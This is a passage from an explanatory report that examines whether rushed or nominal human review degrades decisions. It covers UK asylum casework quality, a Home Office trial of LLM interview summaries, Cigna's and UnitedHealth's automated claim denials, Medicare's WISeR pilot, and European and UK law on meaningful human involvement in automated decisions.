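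In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026), who became chief inspector in October 2025, recalculated the scores for the units that decide most adults' claims. The Home Office's earlier figures come from Cuibus and colleagues, except the 2022/23 figure, which comes from Asian Lite (2024), a news site drawing on Observer reporting.

| Period | Scored 1 or 2, Home Office figure | Scored 1 or 2, inspectors' figure | Scored 5, inspectors' figure |
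|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 76% | not available | not available |
| 2022/23 | 72% | not available | not available |
| 2023/24 | 52% | 45% | 7% |
| 2024/25 | not available | 51% | 7% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 62% | 54% | 6% |

The drop in 2023/24 coincides with the clearance, but some of it may come from a change in scoring. The Home Office introduced a new scoring method in October 2022, and inspectors could not reconcile their figures with the department's. The results also depend on the measure used. Neal reports that between November 2022 and October 2023, 60% of sampled decisions scored 1 or 2 for their reasoning and 56% for following procedures, but only 40% did when the worse of the two scores counted.

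Most unsatisfactory decisions in Tuckett's figures probably had the right outcome, as most of Coinbase's failed alerts probably did. The share scored 5 has stayed at 6% or 7%, as the Home Office has pointed out. Since early 2026 the department has published scores 1 to 4 together as "correct" decisions. *A quick one from me on the stats*, a post on an immigration blog, argues that a 6% error rate is unrealistically low when so many refusals are overturned on appeal.

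According to Cuibus and colleagues, officials made about 108,000 initial decisions in 2025, including 62,000 refusals, and judges allowed 39% of the appeals they decided. If judges would have reversed the same share of all 62,000 refusals, about 22% of the year's decisions would have been wrong by the tribunal's standard, which is three to four times the Home Office's figure.

However, a successful appeal does not prove that the first decision was wrong. Many appeals decided in 2025 concerned earlier refusals, and a person's circumstances can change during the wait. The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) notes that waiting can itself make a claim more likely to succeed on appeal. People with stronger cases may also be more likely to appeal.

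Other evidence suggests the 39% leaves out some bad refusals. A third of the appeals that ended in 2025 were withdrawn, and ECRE's *AIDA country report on the United Kingdom* attributes the vast majority of withdrawals to the Home Office abandoning its refusal. According to Tuckett, 74% of the refusals that the department's pre-appeal review unit withdrew in 2024 were incorrect or partly flawed.

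Appeals also rarely reveal mistaken grants, because few recipients contest them. In August and September 2025, a Home Office team checked 47 grants, found that 37 lacked enough evidence to support a decision, and considered those 37 likely to be incorrect. The sample was small, but the result is hard to reconcile with an error rate of 6%.

### Did haste cause the errors?

The audit results at Coinbase cannot establish what caused the errors. The company chose the three contractors for the audit because its own checks had already cast doubt on some contractors' work, and the worst failure rates each apply to one kind of alert. Nobody has published a failure rate for the other contractors or for Coinbase's regular staff in quieter times, so even with a failure rate as high as 96%, there is no way to tell how much worse the fast review was than a slow one.

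The contractors may have had enough time to review each alert. If 1,000 people shared 100,000 alerts over roughly three months, each had about 100 to review, or fewer than two per working day. New alerts kept arriving and some contractors probably started late, but even with twice as many alerts and half as many days, each person would have had only about seven a day, with about an hour for each. The split was probably uneven, and the regulator did not publish how long contractors spent per alert. The clearest evidence of haste is how quickly Coinbase assembled and trained its workforce.

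The asylum clearance has the same problem, because inexperience alone could have lowered the scores, even with generous deadlines. The Home Office recruited more than 800 decision makers between January and September 2023 without testing them for the skills the job requires. Cuibus and colleagues cite reports that a new caseworker needs 12 to 18 months to become fully productive. According to Tuckett, decision makers who left in the year to May 2025 had typically stayed about 11 months, so many left before they had learned the job.

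Interviews and decisions also showed signs of poor quality before the clearance. In August 2022, four months before Sunak's promise, Home Office assessors reviewed a random sample of claims by Afghans and found only 18 of 42 interviews and 10 of 23 decisions satisfactory. The samples were small and covered one nationality, but they suggest that the deadline did not cause every later error.

Officials made 63% more initial decisions in 2025 than in 2024, while the share of sampled decisions scoring 1 or 2 rose slightly, so the later figures also do not fit a simple trade-off between speed and quality. Caseworkers averaged 13 decisions a quarter, or about one a week, which was twice the 2022 rate but lower than the rate a decade before.

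The two-hour limit on interviews provides the best evidence that time pressure did harm. Tuckett's inspectors read case files in which officials asked applicants to limit their answers and failed to explore important facts. Between October 2024 and June 2025, 17.7% of completed interviews required another one, compared with 2.1% in the 2021 inspection, when interviews had no time limit. A second interview needs another room, interpreter and official, so it uses up some of the time that the limit saved. Bartolucci and Vivo include this kind of repair work in their model of AI-assisted queues.

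Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the time limit, because interviewers in the later period were often less experienced. Inspectors found that poor interviewing accounted for up to 75% of the supplementary interviews in February 2025, which could reflect a lack of either time or skill. The Home Office also disputes the description of the limit, saying that since November 2024 officials have had at least two and a half hours, and up to three where necessary.

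The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, concluded that faster processing had sometimes reduced the quality of decisions. The Home Office said in its *Response to an inspection of asylum casework* (2024) that it had sped up decisions while preserving the integrity of the system. The evidence favours the auditors' view that quality sometimes suffered, but it does not separate the effect of shorter reviews from the effects of rushed hiring, thin training and weaker supervision. Studies that isolate time pressure, such as the one on patent examiners, are better evidence that less time per case leads to worse decisions.

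### Success declared before anyone had measured quality

The timing of events is much clearer than the cause of the quality problems. Coinbase reported its backlog resolved in April 2022, a month after its staff found serious problems and three months before the audit results arrived. The Home Office announced in January 2024 that it had cleared the legacy backlog. EIN's *Backlog of asylum applications awaiting a decision dips below 100,000* reports that about 3,900 of those claims remained undecided and that the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, said it would look into the announcement. The 52% quality score for that financial year was still being reported as new in December 2024.

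When the Home Office paused checks so that specialists could support new decision makers, it became less likely to notice a fall in quality. Tuckett's inspectors found 998 sampled decisions for 2023/24, compared with 3,069 for the following year. The checks were also unreliable. When senior caseworkers re-examined the specialists' assessments of decisions in the year to October 2025, they rated only 38% of those assessments as satisfactory.

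Counting only one queue can hide growth in another. While officials worked through the legacy claims, the backlog of newer claims grew, reaching 91,000 by November 2023. The tribunal queue grew next. At the end of 2025, 49,000 applications were waiting for a first decision and 80,000 for an appeal. Together, these 129,000 cases nearly equal the 132,000 waiting for a first decision at the 2022 peak, though the 2022 figure excludes appeals.

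The legacy clearance did not cause all of those appeals. Refusals rose by 79% in 2025 alone, partly because officials granted a smaller share of claims. But the National Audit Office's 2023 report, *The asylum and protection transformation programme*, had warned that without better coordination the Home Office risked moving backlogs elsewhere instead of resolving them.

### AI summaries of asylum interviews

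The Home Office has since tested AI to save officials' time. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to condense interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares officials in two decision-making units who used the tool with colleagues who did not. The researchers collected records of 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

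Officials with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. Sampled decisions received similar quality scores whether or not officials had a summary, and the researchers concluded that the tool had no effect on quality. However, specialists had checked every summary before an official saw it and withdrawn the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The results therefore don't show what would happen if officials received all of the summaries.

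The 23-minute saving also does not count specialists' time. The percentage saved implies that an official without the tool needed about 72 minutes to review a transcript. To find out what a summary has left out, a specialist has to read the transcript too. If that takes about as long, checking every summary would take about three times as much time as the tool saves. A shortage of specialists had also held back quality checks during the clearance.

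Officials who did not have to check the summaries still had doubts. In the survey, 23% were not fully confident in the information, and only 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of it. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, which made errors harder to find. None of the 11 officials interviewed thought a summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, since some participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed recommendations they had a low opinion of.

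A second tool, which searches the department's guidance on conditions in different countries, saved an average of 37 minutes per case in a separate trial. Together the two tools might save about an hour per case. Caseworkers complete about one decision a week, so that is roughly 3% of their working time. Even if both tools were fully reliable, they would do little to shorten the queue unless they also reduced the number of flawed interviews and decisions.

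The Home Office had put the search tool into all its decision-making units by July 2025. In a 2026 parliamentary answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, a minister confirmed that the summary tool was not yet in operational use. Tuckett's inspectors found that some officials, rather than wait for approved software, had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, without the specialist checks used in the trial.

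## Sign-off in seconds: automated review of health insurance claims

Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied, according to *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a report by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum based on internal company records. The doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure.

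Sign-offs that fast may be nominal review, in which a person signs off without the time, information or authority to reach a different decision. In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before an insurer can refuse it on medical grounds, so a signature can make it look as if the insurer followed the rule even if the doctor never looked at the case.

### How PxDx works

Cigna's software is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". After treating a patient, a doctor bills Cigna with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it considers each procedure medically necessary. If the patient's diagnosis is on the list, the software pays the claim. Otherwise it flags the claim and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Once the director signs off on the denial, the patient gets a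 letter saying that the procedure was not medically necessary.

Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds. According to an internal scorecard, one director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, those denials would take about 40 hours, or roughly an hour per working day.

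Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, explained that an ordinary review often cost more than the claim was worth. Having a nurse screen a claim and a medical director review it could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna paid many cheap claims without review. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review would have cost, so the realistic alternative to a quick sign-off was to pay the claim rather than review it carefully.

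PxDx also prevents a backlog. If doctors spent 9.6 minutes on each claim, like the reviewers in the running example, 300,000 denials would take 48,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full-time for two months. At 1.2 seconds each, the denials take 100 hours.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster for about 50 low-cost tests and treatments, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. It says that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment, and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for denied claims. On a web page about the process, Cigna adds that the software pays 94% of the claims it checks, that PxDx denials are less than 1% of all Cigna claims, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. It says the savings go to its clients, mostly employers, and that directors have no incentive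 to deny claims. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company also says that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If the 300,000 denials were the 6% that the software did not pay, PxDx handled about 5 million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them without delay. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing signed by both sides of a lawsuit, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no alternative. Its main objection is that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim".

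Cigna also says that PxDx involves no algorithm or AI, but in its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether some services are medically necessary. It makes little difference to the patient whether a lookup table or a neural network flagged the claim if the director only signs.

The codes can omit evidence that a test was necessary, as one patient's appeal showed. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the blood test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

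### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. Under their plans, a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it complied because its directors were the ones using the software. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading of the plans, which would let software decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

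Judge Drozd let three patients pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. Two of them could also sue under California's unfair competition law. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed three other patients whose insurance claims, according to records Cigna (2024) submitted, had not gone through PxDx. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong.

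The surviving claims therefore concern how Cigna reached its decisions, and the patients may be able to win without proving that they were owed the money. A denial can be correct under the plan even if the review was nominal, just as many of Coinbase's failed alerts probably had the right outcome.

By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October, the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million members, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Under the two sides' proposed schedule, Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request and the patients have until March to reply. The court had earlier set a trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. Neither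 side has yet had to prove at trial how long Cigna's doctors spent on a claim.

### How many seconds would be enough

At 240 words a minute, an adult reads about five words in 1.2 seconds. Whether that is too little depends on what the doctor is supposed to judge. The table uses assumed lengths of about 50 words for a claim and about 4,000 for a short medical record. It counts only reading time, so an actual review would take longer.

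| Question for the reviewer | What the reviewer has to read | Time per claim | Full-time doctors needed for 300,000 claims in two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the software compare the codes correctly? | Nothing, since a second program can check | None | None |
| Does this look like a coding mistake? | The claim | 12 seconds | 3 |
| Did this patient need the test? | The claim and the medical record | 17 minutes | 260 |
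| Is the list of accepted diagnoses right? | The medical research, once per procedure | Does not depend on the number of claims | A small panel |

A doctor's signature does not help answer the first question. The last question matters a great deal because a mistake in the list affects every patient with that diagnosis, but reviewing claims one at a time cannot settle it.

Reviewing claims in batches can involve real judgement. If 50 claims are for the same test and the same diagnosis, a doctor could spend a minute deciding whether that diagnosis ever justifies that test, which averages 1.2 seconds per claim. But the doctor would have judged the category rather than each patient's case, and that arguably falls short if the plan promises a medical decision on each patient's care.

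Extra time doesn't help a director judge an individual patient's case without the patient's medical record. A director who spent 17 minutes on van Terheyden's two codes would have learned nothing about his bones. A rule that set only a minimum review time could therefore make denials slower and more expensive without making them more accurate.

An average can also hide long reviews, since a doctor who signed off 99 claims at a glance and spent two minutes on the hundredth would average about 1.2 seconds per claim. As in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, that might be sensible if only the hundredth had warning signs. The best evidence of whether the directors' reviews changed any outcomes would be the number of flagged claims they decided to pay, but neither ProPublica's reporting nor Cigna's public defence includes it.

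### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

A reviewer with plenty of time and the full record can still lack the authority to disagree. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest provider of Medicare Advantage plans, alleges this. Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65, and private insurers run the Medicare Advantage version.

The case concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about 6 million others in a database and estimates how many days of rehabilitation the patient should need. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that internal documents show naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's projection. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

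One percent of a 20-day projection is about five hours. If the target applied to each stay, staff had almost no room to depart from the software's projection. If it applied to their average, they could approve a longer stay for one patient only by shortening another's. Either way, the target would put pressure on a reviewer who had read the file carefully and disagreed with the projection.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The estate sued in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, and UnitedHealth was still defending the case in 2026. Humana, another large insurer that used the tool, faces a similar suit.

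### Why few people appeal and most of them win

The nH Predict complaint alleges that patients appealed only about 0.2% of denials but won about 90% of those appeals. Other health insurance figures also show that appeals are rare and often succeed, though the pattern is less extreme.

| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | about 0.2% | about 90% | Plaintiffs' allegation |
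| PxDx | 5% | not available | Cigna's internal estimate, reported by ProPublica |
| Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans | about 20% | about 80% | The chair of a congressional committee, in a 2023 letter |
| All Medicare Advantage plans, 2023 | about 12% | more than 80% | HEALTH CARE un-covered |

ProPublica reported that the committee chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, suggested patients might be paying for care that Cigna's plans should cover if PxDx denials followed a similar pattern. Her figures came from requests for approval before treatment, known as prior authorisation. The comparison is loose because PxDx denials come after treatment and are usually for much smaller sums.

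The Inspector General of the US health department has repeatedly found high reversal rates on appeal. A June 2026 letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026) cites a 2018 report in which 75% of appeals against Medicare Advantage denials succeeded, and a 2026 report that put the figure at 95% for care after a hospital stay. For requests that naviHealth handled, it was 97%, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The letter also cites a 2022 report in which the Inspector General found plans denying care that met Medicare's coverage rules. Unlike the reversal rates, this finding concerns whether the care qualified, regardless of whether anyone appealed.

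In 2023, Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million requests. If patients or their doctors appealed 12% of these denials and won 80% of the appeals, the plans reversed about 307,000, or roughly one in ten. More than 2.8 million denials went unchallenged, and nobody knows how many of them would have been overturned on appeal.

The low appeal rate helps to explain the high success rate. Suppose a patient would gain V by winning an appeal, has a probability p of winning, and counts the time and trouble as costing c. An appeal is worthwhile only if

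p > c ÷ V

If appealing the denial of a $350 blood test takes time and effort that the patient values at $200, the appeal is worthwhile only if the chance of winning exceeds 57%. Patients with weaker cases pay the bill or give up, so those who do appeal win most of the time. Appeals against larger denials should be more common, but a frail patient in rehabilitation may find the process much harder than someone disputing a blood test.

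Appeals also bring in new evidence. Cigna says its directors would reverse a denial if the patient or doctor supplied information showing that the service was necessary. So, as with asylum appeals, a reversal doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. But if the first reviewer saw only the codes, the appeal may be the first time anyone reads the record. Nominal review would produce a high overturn rate, though good review of incomplete files could too.

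An insurer has little financial reason to improve the first decision if few people appeal. Suppose it denies 100 claims of $350 each, five patients appeal and four win. The insurer pays out $1,400 instead of $35,000 and keeps 96% of the money, even if all 100 denials were wrong. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, told ProPublica that from an insurer's point of view it made sense to deny everything and see which claims came back.

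### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026, it began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there must either request approval for more than a dozen procedures or face a review before payment. Six private companies assess the requests with AI, but the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) says a licensed clinician must recommend any non-payment, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

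CMS has reason to suspect waste. An analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, cited by Financial Express, found that the average Medicare payment for a skin substitute, a product used on slow-healing wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. These products made up 83% of Medicare's spending on the services in the pilot.

The contractors earn more when requests do not lead to a paid claim, according to a US Government Accountability Office examination reported in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (2026). A contractor can keep up to 25% of the savings, and CMS's actuary warned that this gave companies "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. Contractors lose their payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but that is a weak deterrent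 if most patients never appeal.

#### How long approvals take

The figures on delay come from organisations with different interests, and they measure different things.

| Measure | Before | Under WISeR | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a request | 1 day if urgent, 3 days if routine | 15 to 20 days | University of Washington Medical System, April 2026 |
| Completion of a procedure | 2 weeks | 4 to 8 weeks | Washington State Hospital Association, April 2026 |
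| Contractor's decision | not available | under 1 day to about 3 days | CMS, in a reply to members of Congress |

The first two rows come from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, published in April 2026. Cantwell represents Washington, and the hospitals that supplied the data have to do the extra paperwork. The "before" figures of one and three days are also suspicious because they exactly match the time limits that CMS sets for WISeR responses. Traditional Medicare seldom required approval for these procedures before, so the figures may be targets rather than measurements.

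The figure of 15 to 20 days is easier to believe, at least for that hospital system, which had almost 100 patients waiting for spinal steroid injections. Hospitals in the association's survey also reported scheduling patients by when approval arrived rather than by need. Some of the delay was administrative. In Washington, only the employee who submitted a request could see updates on the contractor's website, so a request could stall when that person was away.

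In their June letter, the members of Congress questioned CMS's figure of one to three days. They argued that it seemed to cover only the time up to the contractor's decision, although a doctor cannot submit a claim until a tracking number arrives. If so, CMS and the hospitals could both be right. The members asked for the full waiting times, the share of requests refused and the share of refusals reversed, with answers due by 15 July.

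A lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has since produced government records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that the group published in September, which document widespread delays and reports of harm to patients. Further records that followed in October include letters that CMS sent between January and March, challenging four of the six contractors over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials, according to Hanson. CMS therefore knew early on that some contractors were falling behind. The records cover only the first three months, so they don't show whether the contractors caught up.

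#### What happened to the number of procedures

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country, using records from before the launch and from the first six months after it. Relative to the rest of the country, spinal steroid injections in those states fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

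Some of the missing procedures may only have been delayed. If arranging a procedure takes four to eight weeks instead of two, two to six weeks' worth of procedures move out of a 26-week study period. That alone would lower the count by 8% to 23%, even if every patient was eventually treated. This estimate applies Washington's delays to all six states, which may overstate the effect. Monthly figures would help to show whether this happened, because a delay alone should lower the count at first and then let it recover.

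The delays and the drop in procedures don't show whether clinicians are reviewing refusals properly. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports critics' concern that clinicians with heavy workloads will defer to the software. In their letter, members of Congress asked whether reviewers were physicians and whether they worked in the relevant specialty, but not how long they spent on each refusal or how often they rejected the software's assessment. Without those two figures, CMS can confirm that a clinician signed every refusal but can't tell whether the clinician could have decided otherwise.

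## What the law counts as human review

A clinician's signature on a refusal proves only that a person took part. Many laws require more, and European data protection law has the most developed test. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people by automated processing alone, unless a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that adds a human reviewer falls outside the ban, so it has a reason to present even a nominal review as a human decision.

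Under the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), written jointly by the EU's national privacy regulators, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". Spain's regulator, the AEPD, quotes the core of the test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*: to count as human involvement, oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

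### What a backlog does to each condition

An organisation establishes each reviewer's authority and competence once, but every case requires its own information and consideration. A backlog therefore puts most pressure on information and consideration.

Giving reviewers the authority to override a system takes no review time, but that authority can exist only on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support, and advisers could override it. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, and advisers had excessive workloads and little training. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, adds that the advisers' handbook warned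 them that the system recorded every change. Advisers rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment for errors.

Competence means knowing both the subject and the software. The Dutch regulator wants reviewers to understand which inputs matter most to the result and how often the algorithm is wrong. It cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train its reviewers not to adopt the algorithm's results uncritically. Organisations that clear a backlog with new recruits, as Coinbase and the Home Office did, are likely to fall short of this standard, however much time they allow per case.

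Reviewers often need information that the software didn't have. The Dutch regulator gives the example of a blank address field, which an algorithm may treat as suspicious even though the person's address is protected for their safety. Finding that out may take a phone call, which could use up most of the 9.6 minutes that reviewers in the running example have per case. A reviewer who decides from the screen alone saves that time but has only the information the software had.

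Time pressure most directly affects whether a reviewer actually considers the case. The Dutch regulator says that review becomes less meaningful as reviewers have less time, and warns that daily targets can leave them without enough. But it adds that there is "no ideal time unit", because the time needed depends on the decision. The EDPS makes the same point using the example of a photograph. A reviewer can quickly confirm that it shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law.

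### When the score is the decision

A reviewer who meets all of these conditions may still come too late, because software can make the decision that matters before the case reaches a person. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about them. SCHUFA, which calculates the probability that a person will repay, argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision.

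The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. Otherwise, the lender could say that its own staff made the decision, and the agency could say that it did only preparatory work, so nobody would have to justify the score to the applicant.

The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another. Its reasoning seems to apply to a review queue where staff nearly always follow the flag, although the court did not decide that. If it does, the rate at which reviewers agree with the software becomes legal evidence, but a court would also need to know how often they accepted wrong flags.

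#### Being picked for a check

Software that only chooses whom a person examines is easier to defend. In October 2024 the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advised the finance ministry on a system that sends some tax returns to officials and settles the rest automatically. Its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) treats the selection as a decision, but one that does not normally affect people significantly. An ordinary, expected check may take some of a taxpayer's time and reveal errors, but neither effect is enough to trigger Article 22.

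Under the regulator's conditions, the official must know how the selection rule works and be able to judge whether it picked the taxpayer correctly before any consequences follow. Effects that last, recur or spill over into other settings can be significant in themselves, so storing the risk label or sharing it for other uses without meaningful human review will often need its own legal basis. By the same reasoning, a backlog could turn a harmless selection into a significant one. A week-long check is a nuisance, but a check that delays a family's benefit payment for a year arguably has a serious effect, without anyone having decided on it.

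#### Acting first and reviewing later

Some organisations suspend an account or freeze a payment as soon as software flags it, and have someone review the decision afterwards. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated suspensions of drivers, following a complaint on behalf of more than 170 of them. CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, reports in its announcement *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud, and blocked others temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch regulator found that no human took part in these decisions.

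According to Euronext, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. Uber also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations. It has appealed, according to *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a November note from the law firm Mills & Reeve.

The regulator counted the temporary blocks as decisions themselves, because a blocked driver cannot earn. If that view survives the appeal, a later review does not make the original suspension a human decision, and the longer the queue, the more harm the automated suspension does. In the running example, 2,550 cases are waiting after 30 working days. If each flag had immediately suspended a driver, about 2,160 drivers who had done nothing wrong would be unable to work at that point, and a driver flagged that day would wait about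 a week for a reviewer.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that these took effect on 5 February 2026 and moved the law from a general ban towards permission with safeguards. Organisations now have more legal grounds for automated decisions, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

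Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. Reviewers should meet these criteria for every person they decide about. Checking a sample does not count, because the unsampled cases have had no human involvement.

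The ICO's report *Meaningful human involvement* describes employers who scored job applicants with software and believed that their managers made the decisions. In one case study, the software marked each candidate red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review everyone, but read the green applications, looked at some of the amber ones and glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The same recruitment round can therefore include human decisions to accept some candidates and automated decisions to reject others.

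The ICO's test conflicts with an approach to queue management that looked sensible earlier. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a rational reviewer passes low-risk drafts unchecked, and passes more of them as the queue grows. Where each case is a significant decision about a person, every unchecked case counts as an automated decision under the ICO's test.

The UK allows decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided the organisation acknowledges this and applies the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about the decision, let them give their side and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the organisation has one month to act on a request, plus up to two more if the request is complex.

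The ten reviewers could use this route. They receive 585 cases a day and can decide 500, so the software has to settle the rest. If a share s of the people it decides about ask for a human, and those reviews take as long as any other, the number of automatic decisions needed per day is

a = 85 ÷ (1 − s)

To break even on reviewer time, the team needs the software to settle about 94 cases a day if one in ten people asks for human review, and 170 if half do. An organisation therefore saves the most reviewer time when few people use their rights, and it also writes the notices that explain those rights.

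The guidance is not yet final. The ICO consulted on its draft until May 2026, and it must also write a statutory code, which is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

### Human oversight in the AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The GDPR covers decisions about people, whatever technology produced them, while the EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias), interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

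The law requires the provider only to make it possible for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Nobody has to show that overseers resist it, although even experienced radiologists often failed to in experiments that gave them wrong advice.

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification. Before anyone acts on a match, two competent people must each verify it separately, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. This rule doubles the review time each match needs, so a team at 60% utilisation under single review would be overloaded.

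None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, a week before they were due to start. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. The GDPR's rules apply in the meantime.

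Online platforms are covered by a separate law, the Digital Services Act. A platform may remove a post automatically, but Article 20 requires it to let the author complain and bars it from deciding the complaint solely by automated means. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise these decisions. This human safeguard therefore applies only after the removal, and only if the author complains. "Supervise" is also loose enough that a platform could argue it covers staff who oversee a system that drafts thousands of replies, whereas the ICO would want a person to consider each case.

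### US state laws on insurance denials

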